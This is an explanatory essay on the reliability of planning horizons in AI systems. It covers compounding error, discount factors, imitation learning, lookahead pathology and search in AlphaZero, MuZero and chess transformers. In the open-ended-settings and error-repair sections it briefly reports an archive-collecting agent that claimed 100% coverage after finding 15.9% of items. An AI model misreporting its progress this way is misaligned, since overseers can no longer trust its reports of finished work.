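# How far ahead AI systems can plan reliably in open-ended settings

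## What it means to plan ahead, and what counts as reliable

Planning means choosing actions based on what they will lead to later. Programs have done this well for decades in chess and other games, where the rules never change and everyone agrees on what a win is. Developers now also connect language models to web browsers, code editors and company databases and give them jobs that run for hours or days, which makes it a practical question how far ahead these systems can plan before their plans stop being useful. The evidence comes from mathematics, game-playing programs, attempts to apply game-playing methods to real tasks, laboratory tests, measured task lengths, records of agents at work, and forecasting. Researchers have also studied whether machines that plan far ahead would leave people too few choices, at first through argument and proof and more recently through experiments and usage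 studies.

### Four quantities that share a name

Suppose someone is organising a conference for 300 people, six months from now. Before booking a hall, she works out that it would require using a particular hotel, that guests there would need a shuttle bus, and that the bus would delay the start on the first morning. A planner's *lookahead depth* is the number of future steps it considers before acting, so hers is three.

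She then sends several hundred emails, pays deposits and enters registrations, and she may put the wrong date on an invitation that goes to everyone. *Execution length* is the number of steps a system carries out before an error ruins the result.

An AI agent's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR, a Berkeley group that tests AI models, estimates time horizons by timing human experts and fitting a curve to each agent's results, which it reports on a regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If an experienced organiser would need 150 working hours for the conference, the task is 150 hours long on this scale, even though the event is half a year away.

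*Forecast range* is how far into the future predictions still beat a simple baseline. Last year's attendance is a fair baseline for this year's. A prediction made in the first month may not beat it, but one made in the fifth month, when the registrations are in, almost certainly will.

People call all of these a planning horizon, but a system can score high on one and close to zero on another. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then asked them to add up the numbers for a list of words. The list supplies the plan and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge needed, so the models don't have to foresee anything. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave the right total at least 80% of the time on lists of up to 2,176 words. At that accuracy,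 Claude-4 Sonnet managed 432 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. The task measures only execution length, so a model could rank first on it and still be very bad at planning decisions such as choosing a hall. Sinha and colleagues call progress on the task necessary but not sufficient for long jobs in the real world.

OpenAI Five learned by trial and error to play Dota 2, a team video game whose matches last 40 minutes on average, at a superhuman level. It took thousands of actions per match, and its networks chose each one directly from the current situation, without explicitly looking ahead at possible futures. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small decoder networks to predict coming events from the system's internal state. They found signs of its next objectives, such as an attack on a particular tower, 30 to 90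 seconds ahead. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the signal they trained the decoders on faded over roughly two minutes of play. The system was therefore winning 40-minute matches with plans that were detectable perhaps a minute or two ahead.

### The parts of a planner

A *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as having the hall booked, 40 speakers invited and £20,000 left. An *action* changes the state, and the *goal* specifies which states are worth reaching, often through a numerical reward at each step. The *world model* is whatever the planner uses to predict an action's effects. In chess, it is the rules. Elsewhere, it may be a learned predictor or the organiser's expectation that caterers will be slow to reply in August.

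No planner can follow every possible future to its end. If it can take *A* actions at each step, there are *A* to the power *W* possible sequences of *W* steps, so ten actions and six steps give a million sequences. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) discusses planners that look ahead only a fixed number of steps, called the window. At the end of the window, the planner uses a *value estimate*, a guess at how good the situation is. The window can be shorter when that guess is better.

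Many systems also have a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. The planner tries to maximise

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. A small example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much this can matter. An agent stands at a fork, and the right-hand path pays 0, then 50, then −50. The discounted total is 50γ − 50γ², which comes to zero at γ = 0, to 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and to zero again at γ = 1. A very short-sighted agent therefore sees no reason to turn right, and neither does a very far-sighted one. An agent in between takes the path, because it sees the gain clearly and gives the loss behind it too little weight.

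The usual rule of thumb, which *POMRL* (2022) uses, puts the effective planning horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. This equals the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, and at γ = 0.99 it gives 100 steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still carry weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that includes all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 5%, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 299 steps.

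Small changes in the discount factor γ can sharply change an agent's behaviour. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an ordinary reward-seeking agent with one that had an extra incentive to gather information. On a simulated diagnosis task, the two behaved the same when γ was between 0.90 and 0.95, both stopping after about six observations. When γ was 0.99, the agent with the extra incentive succeeded 7 percentage points more often on that task and 22 points more often on a second task.

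A high discount factor reflects how much designers want a system to weigh future rewards, not how far ahead it can foresee. OpenAI Five was trained with a discount factor (γ) of 1 − 1/6300, which gave weight to about 6,300 steps, or some 14 minutes of play. That is several times the distance at which anyone could detect a plan. A planner with a poor world model may even do better if it gives future rewards less weight. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) analyzes a toy world with ten states and two actions, where the true discount factor is 0.99. When the planner had learned its model from fewer than 50,000 samples, the mathematical bound on its losses was tightest with a planning discount factor of zero. Planning with the full 0.99 gave the tightest bound only above 900,000 samples. Such bounds are pessimistic, and intermediate values did best in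 experiments. Even so, the best value in those experiments also rose as the model became more accurate.

### Fixed plans and replanning

The organiser could write down 400 steps on the first day and follow them whatever happens, which would work if her world model was right about everything. *Replanning* means carrying out only the next step or few steps, looking at what happened, and planning again. OpenAI Five seems to have done something like this. In one of its 2019 matches against the world champions, the decoders indicated that the team was about to attack another tower. An enemy hero came to defend the tower 36 seconds later, and the decoders no longer predicted the attack.

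Replanning lets a system with modest foresight reach distant goals. In January the organiser does not yet know who will chair the Thursday afternoon session, but she can start because she knows that invitations come before the programme and that by May she will see who has accepted. For this to work, she needs a rough sense of which next step leads towards the goal (the value estimate again), she has to assess the results honestly, and her mistakes must still be correctable.

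Replanning is not enough when the last condition fails. If she signs a non-refundable contract for a hall with 300 seats, the event depends on her January forecast of attendance, and replanning in May won't add seats. Lookahead depth and forecast range matter most at steps like this one, which nobody can undo.

Replanning after every step also takes a lot of computation, and may be unnecessary when little changes. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe a comparison on data-handling tasks. Agents that made a full plan and revised it only when needed were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before each action, and used only a half to a third as much text. Those tasks were well defined. Chen, Wang and Qu suggest more broadly that step-by-step planning becomes worthwhile as the environment becomes less predictable, but no one has yet tested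 this cleanly.

### Agents, written-out reasoning and memory

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A language-model *agent* is a model connected to tools and run in a loop. The surrounding software, or harness, shows the model the task and the latest observations, carries out the action the model proposes, and feeds back the result for the next step. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and harness together as the agent, which is sensible because neither finishes a job alone.

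A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps, its *chain of thought*, before it answers or acts. Developers train it by rewarding good results, and by October 2025 they were training all major general-purpose models this way, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. On the adding task, DeepSeek-V3, a large model that answered directly, failed within a handful of steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 carried out more than 100. A model can use the written steps to compare options before choosing one, but the steps may just as well contain bookkeeping.

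Chen and colleagues distinguish between task horizon, context length and memory. A task's horizon is the number of successive actions it requires. A model's context length is how much text it can attend to at once. A system's memory is whether information from an earlier step or session is still available later. Each can vary independently of the others. For example, a model with a short context can complete a long task if the harness keeps good summaries. Even with a very long context, a model may start each session without any information from earlier ones.

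*T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work at a computer's command line, describes a case in which only the agents' memory failed. In one training campaign, 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed, and the software kept only a short fragment of the history instead. The agents repeated work they had already finished, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Someone who looked only at the number of turns might have mistaken this repetition for more persistent work.

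### Open-ended settings

Dota 2 is long and complicated, but it is not open-ended. The designers fixed the possible actions, the rules and the measure of success before the first match. In an *open-ended setting* at least one of these is not fully specified in advance. (The word has another technical use: *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) applies it to systems that keep generating new challenges for a learner, which describes a training ground more than a job.)

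Sometimes the request leaves out the rules the agent must follow. Xu and colleagues rank tasks by how much the agent has to discover as it goes. In one of their examples, a customer of a simulated bank wants a card unlocked. The agent must look up the policy, inspect the card, find that it isn't allowed to unlock the card because of a security hold, and offer to pass the customer to the security team.

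In other tasks nobody has defined what it means to be finished. *Forage V2* (2026) gives the example of collecting every item from an archive whose size the agent does not know. Earlier experiments from the same project used a government announcement archive and a collection of historical publications. In those experiments, an agent working alone reported 100% coverage when it had found 15.9% of the items. An agent that wrongly assumes it has found everything will stop early and report success, and better lookahead would do little to prevent this.

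Office work is often vaguer still. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that goals shift during a project and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. A conference, for example, can sell out and still be dull. When people disagree about what counts as success, even counting failures is hard. Lee notes that most AI benchmarks instead use well-defined tasks with results that are easy to check. A task is *verifiable* when a program can check success quickly. Some open-ended tasks are verifiable, such as answering a question whose answer is somewhere on the web, where the agent has to find its own route but the answer can be checked quickly.

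### A rate, and a rate of what

"Reliable" means little without a number. An assistant that gets 80% of invoices right is useful to someone who checks every invoice, but risky if nobody checks them. In aviation, the US regulator has a much stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours (cited in Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

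An average success rate can also hide whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time on ten tasks. One always completes the same five and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on each. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running every task repeatedly, taking the success rate *p* for each, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. The predictable agent scores 1 and the unpredictable one scores 0. The first is more useful because its owner can give it the five tasks it does well and keep the rest.

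They also ask whether an agent still performs well when instructions are reworded or tools fail, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage its failures do. Across 15 models released over 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy. This result comes from only two benchmarks, so it is weak evidence for their claim of an industry-wide plateau, but it is a good reason not to assume that agents become more dependable as their success rates rise.

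The success rate for a plan has to cover the whole job. A conference organiser who does nearly everything right but forgets to book the hall has still failed. Small mistakes in successive steps also build on one another, which researchers call *compounding error*, so a success rate that looks excellent for one step can be very poor for four hundred.

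## Mathematical results on how error grows with distance

If each of the conference organiser's 400 steps goes right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the event, her chance of success is 0.99 to the power 400, or 1.8%. If each step goes right 99.9% of the time, her chance rises to 67%.

### Independent steps and repair

Suppose a job has *H* steps, each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of how the others went, and nobody can repair a mistake. The whole job then succeeds with probability *p* to the power *H*. The length of job that succeeds at a chosen rate *s* is

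H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

The two accuracies are less than one percentage point apart, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, but the better one allows jobs ten times as long. This is why Sinha and colleagues think the returns on better models can look as if they are diminishing when they aren't. The required success rate matters a lot too. At either accuracy, the 50% length is about three times the 80% length and nearly 70 times the 99% length. (METR publishes both 50% and 80% time horizons, so anyone can compare the factor of three with its data.)

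If an agent with a per-step accuracy of 0.99 catches and repairs 90% of its errors before they do any harm, only one step in 1,000 leaves lasting damage. Its effective accuracy is then 0.999, and the job can again be ten times longer. Repairing errors this way may be much easier than making every step ten times more accurate, at least where the agent can run a test and see that something is wrong. It doesn't help when the agent can't detect its errors, as with the archive-collecting agent that reported 100% coverage when it had only 15.9% of the items.

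None of these assumptions holds for real jobs. Sinha and colleagues found that language models are more likely to make mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, so the steps are not independent. Making the models larger did not eliminate this effect, though it was weaker in reasoning models. The effect makes long jobs harder than the formula suggests, but differences between jobs can make them easier. For example, an agent that makes no mistakes on half of its jobs and always makes one early on the other half succeeds 50% of the time, however long the jobs are.

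Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose 399 of the organiser's 400 steps are emails that each go right 99.99% of the time, and the remaining step is choosing a hall, which she gets right 60% of the time. Her overall chance of success is 58%. Another 400 emails would lower it only to 55%, whereas 800 equally difficult steps with the original average accuracy would give 41%. The number of steps is therefore a poor predictor of success when most of the risk is in one decision. Many mistakes also don't ruin the plan, such as a wrong room number on a poster that someone corrects in time.

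### Learning by copying an expert

Developers often record an expert's actions and train a system to copy them. The system learns a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that a copied policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A policy that errs with probability *ε* in the situations the expert meets may make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes over *T* steps.

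The total error can grow with the square of the job's length because one mistake can cause many others. An expert organiser never double-books the hall, so recordings of the expert's work contain no example of what to do after a double booking. In the worst case, a mistake at step *t* of a *T*-step job spoils all *T* − *t* remaining steps. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, adding up ε(*T* − *t*) over the whole job gives roughly T²ε/2 spoiled steps on average.

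Ross and colleagues cite an example, due to Kääriäinen, of a program that learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item. When it is on its own, it has to rely on its previous guess instead. With an error rate of one in 1,000, his formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. Independent errors would give 0.1 and 0.2. (Some errors grow faster still: in chaotic systems such as the weather, they grow exponentially.)

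As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose training the policy on situations that its own mistakes lead to. Their algorithm, DAgger, starts with the expert's recordings. The learner then acts, the expert gives the right action for every situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again with those answers added to the data. DAgger worked better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

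With DAgger, the extra cost is roughly *uTε*, where *ε* is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, as when the organiser sends a correction after a wrong date, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps, *T*. If even the expert can't recover, as with a non-refundable deposit, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the extra cost can again grow with *T*².

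Training language models by rewarding their own attempts may have a similar benefit, because they also encounter situations created by their own mistakes. This could explain why Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models are less affected by their earlier errors, but the finding does not establish the cause.

### Why a poor model favours shorter plans

A planner with a world model has a different problem, because if the model is inaccurate, a plan that is perfect for the model can be wrong for the real world. Planning less far ahead may then work better, as the ten-state toy world suggested. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

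A world with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies, since a policy fixes one action for each state. If the planner knows the rewards but has to estimate where each action leads, the discount factor limits how many of these policies can come out best. With a discount factor of zero, the planner takes the largest immediate reward, so (barring ties) only one policy can come out best, however wrong the model is. As the discount factor rises, more policies can come out best under some model, and close to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 can. The more such policies there are, the greater the chance that one comes out best because it happens to fit the model's errors, which statisticians call overfitting.

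Jiang and colleagues also put an upper limit on how much a planner loses if it uses a discount factor γ when the true one is γ*. The limit is the sum of two costs:

- ignoring distant rewards: R(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ))
- errors in the model: (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

*R* is the largest reward, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *N* is the number of policies that could come out best, and *n* is the number of times the planner has sampled each action in each state. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. Raising γ reduces the loss from ignoring distant rewards but increases the loss from model errors, so an intermediate value is usually best. More data reduces the loss from model errors, which makes it worth planning further ahead.

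The experiments testing this used 1,000 random worlds with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. Each world had 1,000 datasets of each size, ranging from 5 to 50 short trajectories per dataset. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data but on average stayed at about 0.65 or below, which by the usual rule of thumb means a horizon of about three steps instead of 100. I don't expect such a large gap in every setting.

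In random worlds like these, the effects of an action fade within a few steps, so a planner loses little by planning only a short way ahead.

A second experiment used RockSample, a standard test in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. The planner had accurate rules but could simulate only a limited number of possible futures. An intermediate lookahead depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. So a planner with too little computation faces much the same trade-off as one with too little data. When the model is accurate, the loss from planning less far ahead depends on the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies features of the rewards and of the world's dynamics that limit this loss.

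### Why stronger optimisers find more of a model's mistakes

Suppose the organiser is comparing halls that would all serve her equally well, and her estimates of their quality contain random errors. If she looks at ten halls, the one that seems best will on average look about 1.5 standard deviations of the error better than it is. With 100 halls the figure is 2.5, and with 10,000 it is 3.9. A stronger optimiser considers more options, so it is more likely to find one that the world model badly overrates, and the search itself cannot distinguish that option from an excellent one.

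*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a policy's true return is at least its return in the model minus a penalty that grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a model whose probabilities are off by half a percentage point at each step incurs a penalty of 99 times the largest single-step reward. The highest possible total is 100 times that reward, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

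Their remedy is to simulate only short stretches. The system records situations it has actually been in, starts a simulated run from one of them, stops after *k* steps and learns from the result. Errors can then build up over only *k* steps, even if the task lasts for 1,000. Taken literally, their first bound for this method is best at *k* = 0, which means not using the model at all. They therefore measured how quickly a model's error grows as the policy moves away from its training data. The error grew more slowly for models with more data, and when they put a measured rate into the formula, short runs were worthwhile if the model was accurate enough.

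On a task with a simulated one-legged robot, the best results came from lengthening the runs from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step runs kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but gave worse results, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. With a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 steps of experience to match the performance of a leading method without a world model after 3 million. Janner and colleagues checked whether the one-legged robot's policy was exploiting errors in its model, and found that its simulated and real returns agreed closely.

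Later researchers have tried varying the length of the runs. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a planner that learns how much error accumulates around each state and adjusts its horizon to match. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), a run continues only while it stays where the model is accurate enough. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the basic advice of short runs from real states, and its sample code uses five-step runs.

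### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Even a program that knows a game's rules perfectly has to rely on value estimates, and in some games errors in those estimates are enough to make deeper search harmful.

The classic method, minimax, looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position there and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the move that is best for them. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) tested it on a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid with a random 1 or −1 in every square. One player cuts it vertically into equal strips and keeps one, the other cuts that strip horizontally and keeps one piece, and so on until a single square decides the winner. The program estimated a position's value as the share of squares that favoured a player.

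With five choices per turn and seven moves left, the program had to choose between a winning move and a losing one. It chose correctly 59.4% of the time when it looked one move ahead, but only 53.8% of the time, close to chance, when it looked five ahead. When it looked six moves ahead, almost to the end of the game, it was always right. Nau then changed how he filled the board, so that positions reached from the same point tended to be similarly strong. In this version, looking five moves ahead instead of one raised the program's accuracy from 96.9% to 99.8%.

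Minimax repeatedly takes the highest or lowest of several estimates, and extreme estimates are often wrong. The problem is worse when the estimates can take only a few values. Luštrek (2008) explains in *Pathology in heuristic search* that each level of minimax discards high and low values, so soon only two are left. This happens faster when there are more moves to choose from each turn. Nau proved that under certain conditions all the moves eventually receive the same score, and the program has to pick one at random.

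In chess, looking further ahead usually doesn't make decisions worse, because a position and its neighbours tend to be about equally good. Sudden endings probably help too, since a checkmate needs no estimate. Nau reports Pearl's finding that, in one class of games, each extra level of search had to cut the estimation error by more than half to avoid the problem, but that the problem disappeared once some lines of play could end early. However, in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found that looking further ahead was counterproductive in some situations in two chess endgames, modified versions of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle. *Thinking Too Much* describes the effect as a practical problem for programs that find routes across a map.

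Newer search methods can have the same problem. Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one position at a time and averages the results, and a setting called the exploration constant controls how much effort goes to moves that look bad. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied artificial games in which every wrong move by the winning side loses. They proved that more search can worsen decisions in these games even if every value estimate is correct, because the averages for good and bad moves move closer together. The proof requires an exploration constant over 8,000 for a search of 1,000 positions, while programmers normally use a value near 1. Their experiments are more worrying because the effect appeared under a wide range of conditions.

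Open-ended jobs have many possible actions at each step and often only rough value estimates, both of which make this kind of failure more likely. Neighbouring situations usually resemble each other, which reduces that risk. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

### The effective horizon

If a planner may have to try every sequence of actions, long tasks should be hopeless, yet learning programs master some of them quickly. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, offer an explanation. They consider a simple planner that tries every sequence of *k* actions, finishes each one off with *m* rounds of random play, and takes the action with the best average result. The effective horizon is the smallest value of

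H = k + log_A(m)

that finds the best policy at least half the time, where *A* is the number of actions available at each step. The number of steps of experience needed is T²A^H for a task of *T* steps, so what matters most is *H*, which can be far smaller than *T*.

The Atari game Freeway has three actions, and the effective horizon of its first 50 steps is at most 10.2. Looking one action ahead and playing about 25,000 random rounds after each action is enough to plan those steps. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of experience, but two standard learning algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across 155 games and puzzles, the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience one of those algorithms needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

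Random play is informative when good early actions improve the average outcome, even if the reward comes only at the end. If exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the task. Organising a conference is closer to this case, because sending emails and signing contracts at random will not produce a conference. However, the planner can use a trained policy instead of random play, and a system that already roughly knows what organisers do would need to search much less.

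Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate these figures because their games involve no chance and a computer can list every state, in some cases tens of millions of them. Nobody can make such a list for a conference. The other results also depend on quantities that are hard to measure outside a laboratory, such as the model's error in new situations, or how much a mistake worsens the outcome when every later step is perfect. The proofs show what can happen in the worst case and which changes should help, but people have to test a particular system to find out how many steps it will manage.

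## Search in chess, Go and other games

Board games are the easiest place to test a planner because the rules give it a perfect world model. The difficulty is the number of possible futures. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at roughly 30, so the next four half-moves (two by each player) can go about 810,000 ways. The commonly quoted average of 35 gives 1.5 million. With an average of 30, the next ten half-moves can go about 590 trillion ways. Storing an answer for every position is also impractical. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board.

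### Pruning and value estimates

Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program reject a move without examining every reply. If the program has already found a move that keeps the game level, it can reject another move as soon as it finds a reply that wins the program's queen, because the opponent needs only one such reply. The result is never worse than that of a full minimax search. How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. In the best case, with 30 moves per position, a search of four half-moves evaluates 1,799 final positions instead of 810,000, so the program can search about twice as deep with the same effort. Chess programs therefore run a shallow search first and use it to order the moves for a deeper one.

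Most searches still stop long before the game ends, so they need to estimate the value of the positions they reach. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, an open-source program that won the 2016 computer chess championship, did this. Stockfish added up features that people had designed, such as the pieces left on each side, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. This sum is misleading halfway through an exchange of pieces, so the program followed captures until the position was quiet before scoring it. It also took some risks, such as searching unpromising moves less deeply.

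### One cycle of Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced, started with only the rules of a game and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a value estimate. To choose a move, AlphaZero builds a tree of positions by repeating the same cycle, usually called a simulation:

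1. *Selection.* The program starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that it hasn't evaluated yet.
2. *Expansion.* It adds this position to the tree, and the network supplies move probabilities and a value estimate for it. Earlier versions of the method played random moves to the end of the game at this point, which is where the name Monte Carlo comes from.
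3. *Backup.* It goes back along the path and includes the new value estimate in the average for every move on it.

During selection, the program takes the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where *Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *n* is how often the search has tried it, and *N* is how often the search has tried all the moves in that position together. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, use a *c* of about 1.25, which grows slowly as the search gets longer.

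Suppose a position has only two legal moves. The search has tried the first 80 times, and it has an average value of 0.55 and a probability of 0.7. It has tried the second 20 times, with an average value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3. The formula gives 0.66 for the first move and 0.68 for the second. The next simulation therefore goes to the second move, despite its lower average value and probability, because the search has tried it less often. If the second move keeps getting low values, its score drops and the search returns to the first. In a match, AlphaZero plays whichever move it has tried most often.

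AlphaZero also uses its search to train the network. After its practice games, it adjusts the network so that the move probabilities come closer to how often the search tried each move, and the value estimates closer to the games' results. The improved network then makes later searches better. For chess, this training took 44 million games, with 800 simulations per move, and nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

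AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish with a minute for each move, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, or about 4.8 million per move, while Stockfish examined 70 million per second, or about 4.2 billion per move. The match shows that accurate evaluation of positions can replace an enormous amount of search. It doesn't settle which kind of search is better, because the two programs ran on very different hardware. Stockfish has since also been given a neural network to evaluate positions, and Ruoss and colleagues described the 2023 version as the strongest chess program at the time.

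Silver and colleagues also think averaging makes AlphaZero less sensitive than minimax to bad value estimates, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

### MuZero and learned world models

AlphaZero needs the game's rules to compute the result of each move in its search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues removed this requirement with MuZero, which learns a world model. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third part produces the move probabilities and value estimate. MuZero runs much the same tree search as AlphaZero, but through predicted hidden states instead of real positions.

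MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities over the next five steps, so its hidden states don't have to describe the board. In Pac-Man, for example, it can ignore the colour of the walls if the colour never affects the score. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go. On a standard set of 57 Atari video games, it beat the previous best method in 42.

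Extra search during play helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, its searches during training took about 0.1 seconds per move, and it kept getting stronger as search time increased to 10 seconds. In Atari, the improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero already played well without searching, by following the network's move probabilities. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its world model was less accurate in Atari, and that by the end of training the network had already learned most of what search could add.

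### How much of MuZero's success comes from planning

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, removed parts of MuZero's search and measured the effect on its performance. They used eight tasks, including Go on a small 9×9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games and three simulated bodies to control. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

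A version that looked only one step ahead scored 46.7%. Using the full search to set training targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it to choose moves during training instead gave 66.7%. A version that did both scored 90.3%, even though it used no search when tested. Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training. Search during testing made a large difference only in Go and in a task with a swinging two-part pendulum.

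When Hamrick and colleagues limited search to two steps during training, the resulting policies were still reasonably good, even in Go and Sokoban. Two steps of search can take account of much later events, because the value estimate at the end summarises what usually happens afterwards. Typical scores were 4.7 percentage points lower with 625 simulations per move than with the usual 10 to 150.

Inaccurate value estimates caused some of the damage. In one test, Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with a search that tried every action equally. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations were enough to try each one once and pick the one with the highest value estimate. This worked much worse than following the network's move probabilities without search, even when the program used the real rules, probably because the value estimates were poor for actions the trained policy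 rarely took.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found the same weakness in the world model. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The model predicted rewards almost perfectly over very short sequences of actions, but its predictions got steadily worse over five to ten steps. They were also worse for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. Without the network's move probabilities to guide it, search with the learned model failed completely on the lander and on Breakout. Search did better with this guidance, partly because it stayed among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

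This limits what such a planner can discover. An organiser who has only run hotel conferences can probably compare two hotels quite well, but she may badly misjudge the cost of holding the event on a ship. Thinking longer won't help if all her expectations come from hotels.

MuZero can be superhuman with a flawed model because many of the errors cancel out. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the pictures were good for the first few steps and blurry after 20. They were worse in Atari games, where small moving objects such as the ball often blurred. MuZero's value estimates in Go also became less accurate the further ahead it looked. But some were too high and others too low, so their average was much more accurate than a single estimate.

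In the same experiments, a search with 400 simulations reached an average depth of about 15 moves in Go and Gomoku, and one with more than 10,000 reached about 30, so doubling the depth took at least 25 times as much search. The extra search made MuZero stronger in both board games. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands, probably because the errors no longer cancelled out.

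### Strong chess without search

A network trained on the results of search might play well without searching itself. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion examples. The transformer learned to predict these estimates, and it plays by rating each legal move once and choosing the one with the highest rating.

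In blitz games on Lichess, the largest version reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The same version also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was correct.

Against other programs its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, in which some played both with and without tree search:

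| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 (the transformer's teacher) | – | 2711 |

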